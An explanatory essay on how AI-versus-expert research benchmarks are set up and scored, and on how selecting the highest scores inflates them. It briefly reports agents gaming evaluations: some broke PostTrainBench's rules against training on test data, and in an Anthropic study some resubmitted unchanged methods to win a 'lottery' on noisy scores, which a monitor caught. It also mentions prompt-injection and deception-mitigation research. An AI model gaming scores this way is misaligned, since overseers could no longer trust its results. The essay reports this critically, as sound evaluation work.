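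A drug-discovery benchmark called the DO Challenge shows how much human scores can vary with working conditions. The task is to find the best 1,000 of a million candidate structures, each of which places a molecule in a protein. Participants can measure the true value of at most 100,000 of them and submit a list of 3,000 up to three times. The score is the share of the top 1,000 on the list. Deep Origin, the company behind the benchmark, reports the following results from 2025:

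| | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 competing teams | 10 hours | 16.4% |
| Deep Thought, an AI system (best result) | 10 hours | 33.5% |
| One expert | 10 hours | 33.6% |
| A team that continued after the contest | Extended | 37.2% |
| Another expert | No limit | 77.8% |

Deep Thought's score could be reported as twice the winning team's, as equal to one expert's, or as less than half of another's. The ten-hour limit only partly explains why these comparisons differ. Different people produced the scores of 33.6% and 77.8%, both outside the contest, so some of the gap may reflect skill. The team that continued after the contest is better evidence for the effect of time. No team scored above 16.4% in the contest, so this one at least doubled its score afterwards, though it may also have learned something from the contest's outcome.

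Specialty may matter here too. Both experts had backgrounds in drug discovery as well as machine learning, whereas the organisers selected teams for experience in machine learning and software engineering. Given the same ten hours, the expert scored twice as high as the best team. Contestants could use AI coding assistants, which probably improved most teams' results.

By 2026, AI systems had also outscored the expert who had no time limit. Deep Origin ran Claude Opus 5 six times, in two different software set-ups, and it scored between 53.4% and 92.2%. Three of the six runs beat the expert's 77.8%. This time the conditions may have favoured the machine, because the benchmark and example solutions had been public since April 2025, before the model's release, while the experts had started with no knowledge of the task.

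Deep Origin looked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark. When given the title and abstract of the 2025 paper, the models recognised the study but could not reconstruct the task or its scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model that also came out after the solutions were public, scored only 27.3% to 30.7% in three runs. Exposure to the solutions is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores on its own, although it may have contributed. The evidence on human performance is weaker, because the estimate of what experts can do with unlimited time comes from one person.

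### TasteVal's attempt to match conditions

Jaffe and Sherburn went further than most researchers to equalise conditions in TasteVal, their October 2026 test of experiment design. To separate judgement from programming skill, they have the participant describe each experiment in words, while a fixed AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Claude is not told whether the participant is a person or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced graphics processor (GPU), within 120 hours of clock time.

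The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before they started, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review. At that stage they knew only roughly what problem they would face. This preparation gives people some of the background that a model gets from its training, and few human baselines include it.

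The main result is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert on a task needs 20 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. When their final scores differ, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the expert's time to reach the lower score by the model's, counting the full budget as the time for whichever scored lower. They then average the ratios over runs and tasks.

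This method can exaggerate a lead. Suppose the expert finds her best solution after 25 hours and fails to improve on it in the remaining 15, while the model passes her score at hour 20. The method counts all 40 of her hours and gives the model a multiplier of 2, although it reached that score only 1.25 times as fast. The same rule can also exaggerate how far behind a model is. The multiplier is therefore more useful for telling who is ahead and for following progress over time than as a literal measure of speed.

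Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval entirely above parity with the experts. Claude Fable 5.1's was 1.68, but its interval, from 0.76 to 3.81, includes parity. Both models refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, though an employer might count them as failures. Scoring everyone on only the other seven tasks gave Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.25.

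The lead is recent. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as Intology's announcement, had a multiplier of only 0.14 on the four tasks for which they report its results separately. This makes the missing details about Locus more important, though it does not refute the claim about Locus, a different system tested on different tasks.

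Some conditions still differed. Working through another model might handicap anyone used to writing code directly. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 4.8, whose multiplier was 0.84 when it worked through the separate coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error. The test involved no people, so researchers may still be hindered more than models when they cannot write the code themselves. The experts also could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which makes sense for comparing ability, but many researchers now normally have such help.

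An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including a salary of $119 an hour, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. With an expert's budget, the model could have thought for longer or made about 30 attempts. It is uncertain how much this would have helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, but the interval for the change in the multiplier runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

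The experts and models did receive the same feedback, a reliable score after each experiment, but researchers at the frontier rarely have such a clear signal. Having one may help models in particular. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Such care should matter more when scores are noisy or unavailable.

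Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The lower figure does not show that experts are better when feedback is poor, because the experts had worked with the scores and did not repeat the tasks without them. Their results would probably have fallen too, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with people under the same restriction.

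## When the opponent is a finished product or a released model

Experts made the finished product or released model earlier and for their own purposes. An AI system that scores higher has produced something better by that measure, but how much we can infer about the experts depends on what they were trying to achieve, their budget and how long ago they did the work.

The people who built a finished product or released model may have had goals that the benchmark doesn't measure. A program that colleagues will maintain has to be readable, and a widely used software library has to run on many kinds of hardware. A benchmark that measures only speed therefore compares an agent that aimed for speed with people who gave some of it up for other qualities. Experts also stop when their work is good enough to use or publish, and an AI system tested a year later can use whatever the field has learned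 since. But a reference can also represent far more effort than a recruited participant would make. A published method may have taken a team a year, whereas even TasteVal's well-supported experts had at most 40 hours of computing.

The AI system may also have access to the score it has to beat, and can then keep working until it passes. In *FrontierCS 2*, for example, agents receive a score for each change while they are still working. In other benchmarks the agent starts from the experts' work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives agents published machine-learning methods for 20 scientific benchmarks and measures how much they improve on them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average gain, 10.4% on held-out data. Two gains of 64% and 46% make up more than half of the total, and the other 18 results average about 5%. Starting from a published method doesn't guarantee that the agent will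 at least match it, because a change can hurt performance on held-out data. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 4% higher than the published method's.

### The 86 wins over expert solutions

According to EconoTimes, each run in the study behind Claude Opus 5.5's 86 wins on scientific coding tasks began with an existing program. The model had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it and could check its progress on development data. It won a task if its final program scored higher than the expert solution on hidden test cases.

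The hidden tests make the result more credible, and most of the wins were fairly large. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the reference by more than five points on 72 of the 100 tasks and by a smaller margin on 14. Each model had only one run per task, so some of the narrower wins could become losses on another attempt, but Claude Opus 5.5 would still have a clear majority if all 14 did.

The article does not name the study or report who wrote the reference solutions, how long that took, or whether the writers knew how the programs would be scored. It also does not report how good the starting programs were. If the reference scored 72, a model given a program that scored 70 would need only a small improvement to win, while for a model given a program that scored 10, most of the winning score would have to come from its own changes.

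Other models won often too. GPT-6.1 Sol beat 81 references, GLM-5.3 beat 67 and Grok 4.7 beat 61. That four models from four companies all beat most of the references could mean that all four are better than experts at this work, or that many of the references left obvious room for improvement. Researchers could test this by giving experts the same starting programs, development data and 12 hours. If the experts also beat 80 or 90 of the references, the wins would show that the models can do what a competent person can do in half a day, which is useful to know but weaker than the headline. Without such a test, the result supports the conclusion that Claude can usually improve a working scientific program beyond an existing solution when it has a way to measure progress.

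### Published results in science

*NatureBench* (2026) takes 90 tasks from papers in Nature group journals, such as predicting properties of proteins or analysing single cells. It includes only papers that claimed the best result so far on some measure of quality, so the experts had at least been trying to do well on that measure. The agent receives the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method. It has four hours and at most one GPU, and cannot search the web.

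To compare tasks with different measures, the designers calculate a relative gap:

g = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|,

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. In June 2026 the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result (g ≥ 0) on 47.8% of the tasks. It beat the result by more than 10% (g > 0.1) on 17.8%, or 16 tasks.

The 10% threshold is much harder to reach on some tasks than on others. If a published method is 95% accurate, even a perfect agent would be only 5.3% better, so it could not count as a clear win. If the task measures error instead, reducing the error from 5% to 4.4% would be enough. The 17.8% therefore probably misses some real improvements and includes some modest ones. The 47.8% is too lenient, because it includes ties and leads of any size.

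Four hours on one GPU is often much less than the original research used. To check the tasks, the designers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original paper for each one and told it to reproduce the method. It came within 5% of the published result, or exceeded it, on only 30 of the 90 tasks. The designers attribute the failures on the other 60 to the limited time and hardware and to the agent's own shortcomings. An agent that falls short of a paper's result under these conditions might therefore match it with the paper's budget. The models have also improved since June.

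The conditions favour the agent in another respect, because it can submit answers repeatedly during a run and each time see its score on the hidden test and its distance from the published result. It can then adjust its method to suit those test data, which may raise the score more than it improves the method. Many of the researchers who produced the published results could also see their test results while they worked, so they may have done the same to some extent.

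*NatureBench* reports that 45.5% of the valid successes came from recasting a scientific problem as a familiar kind of prediction task, and contrasts this with genuine scientific invention. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because most of the original papers also adapted established methods to a new scientific setting. But the agents did not choose the question or collect the data. *NatureBench* tests whether an agent can find a competitive method once scientists have defined the problem and established what a good result looks like.

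### Production software on a short budget

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, compare agents with software that large teams of engineers have built to develop and run AI models. There are six tasks, one for each layer of that work. Agents have between 4 and 12 hours, a simple program to start from and no internet access. The researchers ran the engineers' software on the same tasks and hardware. They call its scores human baselines, but they are expert-made references, since nobody attempted the tasks within the time limit. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, beat five of the six:

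| Task | Reference | Reference's score | Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (lower is better) | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 |
| Prepare a model for later training | PRISM data mixture | 0.175 | 0.319 |
| Train a coding agent | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 |
| Run a large model for many users | SGLang | $8.18 per GPU-hour | $11.52 per GPU-hour |
| Build software for a coding agent | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 |
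| Share a computing cluster among 28 models | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 |

The researchers tried hard to find suitable references. For the first task, they trained two OLMo models for 12 hours each and used the better one. But the OLMo team had designed its recipe for a much longer training run. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments to a model, towards the end of training. The reference lowered it only in the last 1.3% of its run, while Opus 5.5 lowered it over the last 40%. Opus 5.5 got the better result with about half as much computing, so it clearly beat the recipe on this budget. But an OLMo engineer asked to train a model in 12 hours might also have changed the recipe, perhaps in the same way.

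SGLang, the reference for running a large model, was built to run many models for many kinds of user. Opus 5.5 wrote its program for one model, one type of GPU and one kind of traffic, to maximise a simulated income. Its 41% advantage over SGLang reflects both good engineering and this specialisation. When the researchers repeated the task with four lower settings for how much the model thinks, Opus 5.5 beat SGLang twice and lost twice.

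The lead over Claude Code depends on one successful run. The researchers ran each piece of software on the test's two bug-fixing tasks with three different models. Opus 5.5's software succeeded in three of these six runs and Claude Code in two. Each success adds one fifteenth to the score, so without its extra success Opus 5.5 would have scored 0.401 and lost. On the coding-agent training task, where the reference scored slightly higher, each side's model solved 18 problems that the other's did not. Neither result shows that one side is better.

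The researchers summarise the six tasks by dividing each of the agent's scores by the reference's, inverting the ratio for the first task, and averaging the results. Opus 5.5 averages 1.25, where 1 means parity. Its ratio on the second task is 1.82, and the average of the other five is 1.14. On the second task, Opus 5.5 trained the model to complete its answers in the formats that the later training stage would mark. More than half of PRISM's training text is raw web pages and code, which might help in uses that the three final tests do not cover.

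Despite these reservations, it is impressive that one agent built working versions of all six systems, most of them competitive with mature software. The other ten agents averaged 0.60. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills to take over AI development entirely, though they acknowledge that their tasks are smaller than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes the model, reported in September 2026 that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic was describing the work of a research scientist or engineer, which is different from building a system to a stated goal in half a day.

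### Released models and post-training

A company's released AI model can also serve as the reference. A language model starts as a base model, which is trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It may contain a great deal of knowledge, but it is awkward to use because it might follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into a usable assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, and often also on problems, rewarding answers that pass a check or that people prefer.

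Companies that share their models openly often publish both the base model and the finished assistant, known as an instruct model. An AI agent can therefore start from the same base model as the company's engineers and try to produce a better assistant. This removes one common source of unfairness, but the engineers' goals, budget and data may still be very different from the agent's.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a comparison with four small base models and seven tests, including mathematics, programming, creative writing and medical advice. For each of the 28 pairs of model and test, an agent has ten hours on one H100, a powerful GPU, to raise the model's score. It can search the web for data and choose any training method, but it must not train on the test questions or substitute another model. Some agents broke these rules, and runs that an AI judge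 flagged for this received the untrained model's score.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the companies' own instruct models and 7.5% for the base models. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format. When the researchers showed them a few worked examples first, their average rose to 18.1%, so much of the agent's gain over 7.5% may have come from teaching the models how to answer.

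On a few combinations, however, an agent's model outscored the company's. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own instruct model. Function calling means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. A journalist could fairly report in a headline that an AI agent had outperformed Google's engineers on this test by 22 points, with one GPU and ten hours.

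### When a specialist beats a generalist

Google's engineers wanted a model that could chat, write, solve problems and behave safely as well as call functions, whereas the agent could sacrifice everything else for a higher score on one test. Google's model scores 67% on function calling, and the agent's scores 89%. The benchmark tests the agent's model only on the task it was trained for, but suppose that on each of nine other tests Google's model scored 60% and the agent's scored 20%. The agent's model would still win the comparison, but it would be a much worse assistant. Rank and colleagues likewise conclude that agents can beat human engineering on narrow targets, but they don't show that agents could replicate a company's whole post-training process.

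A second case from the benchmark suggests that the company's goal matters. Hugging Face had specifically trained its SmolLM3-3B model to use tools. An agent still beat it on function calling, but by only seven points (91% to 84%). Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a higher reference score leaves less room for a large lead.

The specialisation also favours the agent in the overall average. Its 23.2% comes from models trained separately for each test, while a company's single instruct model is tested on all seven. The agent still fell well short, but it had far less computing power, since official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. The comparison between 23.2% and 51.1% therefore does not show how an agent would do with a company's budget, or how a company's engineers would do in ten hours.

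Later results are considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a group of agents that searches the research literature for training methods, then tests one change at a time. Using the model GLM-5.2, the group scored 39.0% on the same benchmark in November, ahead of a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol with 36.2%. The group closed 72% of the gap between the base models and the official ones, compared with 36% for the best agent in March. It also averaged 92% on function calling across all four base models, against 85% for the official models, so the earlier win was not limited to Gemma. But it scored 11% on competition mathematics, where the official models scored 29%, and 35% on creative writing, where they scored 70%.

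Agents were held back partly because they tended to stay with their first plan. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that agents changed their basic training strategy between successive attempts only 2.1% of the time. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that diagnosed problems. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap to the official model on three tests with one base model, compared with 49% without it. It still rarely changed strategy. When a person told it to switch during a run, it scored up to 17 points higher than when it continued on its own. An agent's score on this benchmark therefore depends partly on how much guidance people build into the set-up.

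### Athanor and the claim to match or surpass

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, because the agents had to produce one general model. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, with eight GPUs each, had 104 hours to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents' model was compared with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Alibaba's own instruct model from July 2025. The agents could use public data and share their work, but could not use any outside model to generate training data. People gave them no research advice. The project cost about $12,000.

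The agents aimed for a high average score on six development tasks: mathematics, logic, programming, knowledge, following instructions, and completing household chores in a text-based game. The researchers then measured the chosen model on six held-out tasks, which tested the same abilities with different questions and whose existence was hidden from the agents. Testing a single general model on held-out tasks addresses the main weakness of the function-calling result.

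The paper concludes that the agents' model "matches or surpasses" Alibaba's on average. The agents worked under the original rules, which limited the length of answers. The researchers later measured the models again with longer limits, partly because models that reason at length had often run out of space.

| | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Original rules** | | |
| Agents' model | 66.1 | 46.7 |
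| Alibaba's instruct model | 66.4 | 48.0 |
| **Longer answers** | | |
| Agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's instruct model | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Alibaba's hybrid model | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Alibaba's reasoning model | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The headline uses the second round, in which the agents' model is ahead by 0.8 points on the development tasks and 0.3 on the held-out ones. It is behind on both under the original rules. Neither round is obviously unfair. The longer limits applied to every model, and the researchers checked that Alibaba's instruct model did not do better with the settings Alibaba recommends for it. But the order of the two models depends on a measurement choice that has little to do with which is the better assistant.

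The differences are also too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers compared the two models question by question, the 95% interval for the agents' lead with longer answers ran from −0.8 to +2.4 points on the development tasks and −2.0 to +2.6 on the held-out tasks. Under the original rules, the held-out interval was −4.0 to +1.3. All three intervals contain zero, so the data are compatible with either model being slightly better.

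A very small test can miss even a large difference between two models, so a result that is not statistically significant does not by itself show that they are equal. Here the intervals are narrow enough to be informative. The second held-out interval makes it unlikely that the agents' model is more than two points worse than Alibaba's on tasks of this kind, though the first allows a deficit of up to four. The claim that the agents' model "matches" Alibaba's to within a few points is well supported. The claim that it "surpasses" Alibaba's is true of the averages in one of the two rounds, but the evidence does not establish that it is the better model.

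### How the average hides different strengths

The two models have similar averages but very different strengths. With longer answers, the agents' model scored 95.6 on the household game in the development set, against 81.8 for Alibaba's, but 63.0 on logic, against 79.5. Every task has equal weight in the average. Without the game, the agents' model falls behind by 1.8 points on the development tasks and 1.2 on the held-out ones. Under the original rules, it falls behind by 3.7 and 4.2.

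The agents had trained their model on recorded solutions to the game, and Alibaba may have had little reason to do the same. This does not make the game an invalid test, particularly since the improvement carried over to types of chore the agents had not seen. Leaving out a task after seeing the results can also favour either side. Without logic, the agents' model would lead by 4.3 points on the development tasks and 3.4 on the held-out ones. The overall tie therefore depends on this mix of tasks, and Alibaba's model is still the better choice for logic puzzles.

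The choice of opponent matters even more. Alibaba had also released Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model built from the same base. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and with longer answers it scored 80.5 on the development tasks and 63.0 on the held-out tasks, about 13 and 15 points above the agents' model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues report these scores and state that the agents have not reached the level of Alibaba's reasoning models.

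The reasoning model is arguably the closer comparison. The agents trained their model on examples of written-out reasoning, so it also reasons at length before answering, whereas Alibaba intended the instruct model to answer more directly. Under the original limits, the agents' model ran out of space on 18% of the logic questions and 24% of the mathematics questions, compared with 1% and 10% for the instruct model. Longer answers take more time and computing, which a user would have to pay for. The agents' model therefore uses more computing per answer to reach the same average as the instruct model, and it scores well below the reasoning model, which works in the same way.

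### What the agents inherited

The agents could see the instruct model's development score, though their instructions did not set it as a target. The researchers also gave them starter code that, when run unchanged, raised the base model's development score from 16.1 to 36.4, about two fifths of the total improvement under the original rules. Most of the agents' first training data came from a public collection of reasoning examples that its publishers had generated with a stronger model. The agents could also draw on more than a year of later research, since the reference dates from July 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

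Alibaba has described training its small models to imitate its much larger ones, a method that helped its engineers but that the rules forbade the agents to use. But the engineers also had to meet customer needs that these tasks do not measure. It is therefore hard to say which side had the easier job, and the result does not show whether the agents or the engineers are better researchers.

The result comes from one project with one small base model. All four agents submitted models of about the same quality, but they had been sharing their work, so their successes are not independent. The scores are reasonably reliable because they are averages over repeated evaluations of the chosen model, not its best result.

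In March, the best agent on PostTrainBench scored far below the official models, even when it could train a separate specialist model for each test. By the autumn, a team of agents with much more computing power had produced a single model that performed about as well as a commercial instruct model on held-out tasks. Even allowing for every objection above, agents can now carry out this kind of post-training, but the results don't show that they do it better than the company's engineers. The agents' lead is within the margin of error, and the same engineers had already released a stronger model.

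## How choosing the highest score inflates it

The highest score in the Athanor agents' search was 66.9, which would have put them ahead of Alibaba's instruct model at 66.4. Zhou and colleagues instead reported 66.1, the submitted model's average over three evaluations. The average is more trustworthy because a search that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint (a saved version of the model) tends to keep one that scored high partly by luck. Selection inflation is the part of a chosen candidate's score that comes from this luck and disappears when someone measures the candidate again.

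### The arithmetic of picking a winner

A candidate's true quality is the average score it would get if researchers could measure it endlessly. A single measurement differs from that average by some noise:

measured score = true quality + noise.

Noise is as likely to raise the score of a randomly picked candidate as to lower it, but it has probably raised the highest score. Suppose 100 copies of the same model take a test, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 points above the model's true quality, even though no copy is better than any other.

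The 2.5 comes from a standard result. If N numbers come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of the highest is

c = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a number falls below x. Any of the N numbers can be the highest, and the other N − 1 must then fall below it.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Let T be the variance of their true quality and S the variance of the noise. If the two are independent, measured scores have variance T + S, so the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is c√(T + S). If both are also normally distributed, the expected real part of that lead is

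real lead = T/(T + S) × measured lead.

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is just T, because the noise is unrelated to quality. With T = S = 1, half of any lead is real:

| Candidates | Expected highest of N standard normal draws | Winner's measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
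| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Suppose these units are percentage points, the average candidate's true score is 60%, and an expert scores 62%. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 63.5% and appear to beat the expert, but its true score will be about 61.8%. The search was still worthwhile because it found a candidate nearly two points better than average, though it would be a mistake to report 63.5% as that candidate's ability.

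Inflation shrinks when candidates differ more in quality. If T is 9 instead of 1 and the noise stays the same, the highest scorer of 100 candidates has a measured lead of 7.9 points, of which 7.1 are real. Luck adds the other 0.8 points, down from 1.8 when T is 1, because a mediocre candidate is rarely lucky enough to overtake a good one.

The fraction T/(T + S) equals the correlation between two sets of scores for the same candidates, so researchers can estimate it by measuring every candidate twice. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that about 80% of the winner's lead is real. These formulas are only approximate when each candidate is a modified version of an earlier one, because such candidates resemble each other and 100 of them usually vary less than 100 independent ones.

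### Fit to the test questions

A candidate can also score high because it happens to suit the particular questions on the test. For example, three questions might depend on an obscure fact that one model has learned. That model will answer all three correctly every time, so repeating the test will not reveal the advantage, but a test with new questions will.

Suppose the variance of true quality is 9, the variance of fit to the particular questions is 4, and the variance of measurement noise is 3. The total is 16, so measured scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 100 candidates scores about 10 points above the average. On average, 5.6 points of this lead come from quality, 2.5 from fit to the questions, and 1.9 from measurement noise. The lead falls to about 8 points if researchers repeat the test with the same questions, and to 5.6 if they use new ones.

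The fit to the questions can be much larger when a developer keeps changing a system in response to its scores on a small test. In *AppSci-Bench*, models building an AI agent write their own tests for it and keep a new version only if it does better on them. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote about eight test cases. Across 13 of its builds, the agents' scores rose an average of 16.9 points on Claude's own tests but only 3.2 points on the benchmark's held-out tests. Claude's tests may also have used different scoring rules, which could explain part of the difference.

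### Athanor's repeat measurements

During the Athanor search, the agents found that their best scores tended to fall when they repeated an evaluation. From the second day, they re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of these, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection, this should happen about half the time, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about three times in a thousand. But the first score was only 0.4 points higher on average, and never more than 1.1 points higher.

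The excess was small partly because the candidates differed in real quality. The agents evaluated 174 checkpoints, and the best score rose from 16.1 for the base model to the mid-60s, so luck could change the ranking only among checkpoints of similar quality.

The repeat evaluations also used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised the first and later scores alike. On five of the six tasks, the evaluator had the model choose its most likely next word at every step, which left very little random variation between runs.

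An excess of 0.4 points would be negligible in most comparisons, but the submitted model and Alibaba's differed by only 0.3 points under the same rules. The 0.4 is also an average over 23 good candidates, and the highest score was probably inflated by more.

The repeat evaluations used the same questions, so checking whether the agents had fitted their model to those questions required the held-out tasks. The agents' model closed 99% of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's on the development tasks and 97% on the held-out tasks, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the agents' gain was therefore real improvement in the abilities tested.

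### 163 methods against six ideas

Selection also distorts a comparison when one side chooses from many more candidates than the other. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) compares how well AI agents and human researchers correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The work comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

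For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Its score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents used each score to plan their next attempt.

For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea. The study's team turned each idea into code and trained a model with it three times, but the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its results.

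A figure on the report's first page includes two bars for deception, labelled "Average best AAR-proposed idea" and "Average human-proposed idea". (AAR means automated alignment researcher.) According to Anthropic's summary of the report, the first bar is 85% and averages only the best method from each of several runs, while the second is 20% and averages all six ideas that the human researchers submitted on deception.

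Comparing the agents' best method with the best human idea gives a lead of about 14 points instead of 65. In the run that the report describes in detail, the agents proposed 163 methods for deception, and the best closed 82% of the gap. Anthropic says this was 20% better than the best human idea, which must therefore have closed about 68%.

Even this comparison is between the best of 163 and the best of six. If Claude's methods and the researchers' ideas had the same average quality and the same spread, the best of 163 would on average beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations (2.7 above the mean against 1.3). The agents could also learn from each result. The comparison therefore cannot show whether Claude's typical idea is better than a researcher's.

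Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases Claude's result upwards, and say they do not treat the comparison as direct. The abstract of a later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), calls the human methods "one-shot".

Measurement noise probably does not explain the whole 14-point lead. Even if all 163 methods were equally good, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 5 points for the best score to be 14 points too high on average. Because the methods weren't equally good, the noise would have to be even larger. More likely, most of the lead is real and Claude achieved it by making many attempts and building on the results.

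That would still be useful to anyone who wants a better training method. The two sides' working times were fairly close. Claude's team of five agents took 9.7 hours, or about 48 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea on deception, while the six people had eight hours each, or up to 48 person-hours in total. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

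Claude's best method also beat the best human idea on the other six behaviours, but some of these wins mean little. There was only one human idea for power seeking. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model's general abilities had not suffered. A method scores zero overall unless it improves all of the three to five benchmarks. An agent that got zero could correct the problem and try again, but a researcher could not.

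Some of the agents tried to exploit noise. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these repeats reached the top three for its behaviour, and Chen and colleagues excluded them all.

### What the held-out checks add

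The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each behaviour from them entirely. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest development score did better than the untrained model, which is good evidence that the agents made real improvements. But these comparisons did not include the human ideas, so they do not show whether Claude's lead over the researchers would hold on new tests.

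They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. For these audits, they chose from the leading methods the one with the highest score on the hidden benchmark. Choosing by that score could inflate it too. The Petri audits played no part in the choice, so they are the cleaner test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of them.

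Two further experiments suggest how much of a high development score carries over. In one, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it is reading. The agents received scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On three other benchmarks, it closed 69% of the gap on one and 2% on another, and made the model worse on the third. This supports the study's usual practice of scoring each method on several benchmarks.

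The other experiment compared methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri rated dishonesty from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the winner's higher development score brought no measurable improvement over the middle method. On prompt injection the winner was slightly better, at 2.1 against 2.5. Selection inflation and fit to the benchmarks could produce this pattern, but so could a limit on how much these small models can improve. Because they tested only four methods for each behaviour, Chen and colleagues do not choose between these explanations.

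In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its own alignment training. Petri scores were used both to guide this search and to measure the final result, so the 65% may be inflated. If so, the real shortfall is larger than seven percentage points.

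### AppSci-Bench's "successful" builds

Leaving out failures also selects for high scores. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the average of three "successful" builds by Claude Opus 4.8. If the researchers kept running the model until it had three successes, or dropped the failures, the average would overstate the model's ability.

The paper's other results show that this did not happen. Counting every failed build as zero leaves the average for Opus 4.8 unchanged on each of the seven tasks. The model also produced a usable agent in all 42 of its builds with this software, so the word "successful" excludes none of them.

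Selection favours the humans when the paper compares the better of their two attempts with the model's average. Across the seven tasks, the model averages 54% and the humans average 58%. Taking the better human attempt on each task raises the human figure to 66%. The model beats the human average on three tasks, but it beats the better human attempt on only one.

The benchmark's main score has the opposite effect from choosing a model's best build. For each test case, it takes the lowest score among three builds, to reward models that work reliably. Claude Opus 5 averages 58.3%, but its main score is 44.7%, so comparing its main score with an average human score would understate the model's performance.

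### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also select a model before its score becomes public. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and converts the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the rating of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories.

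Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

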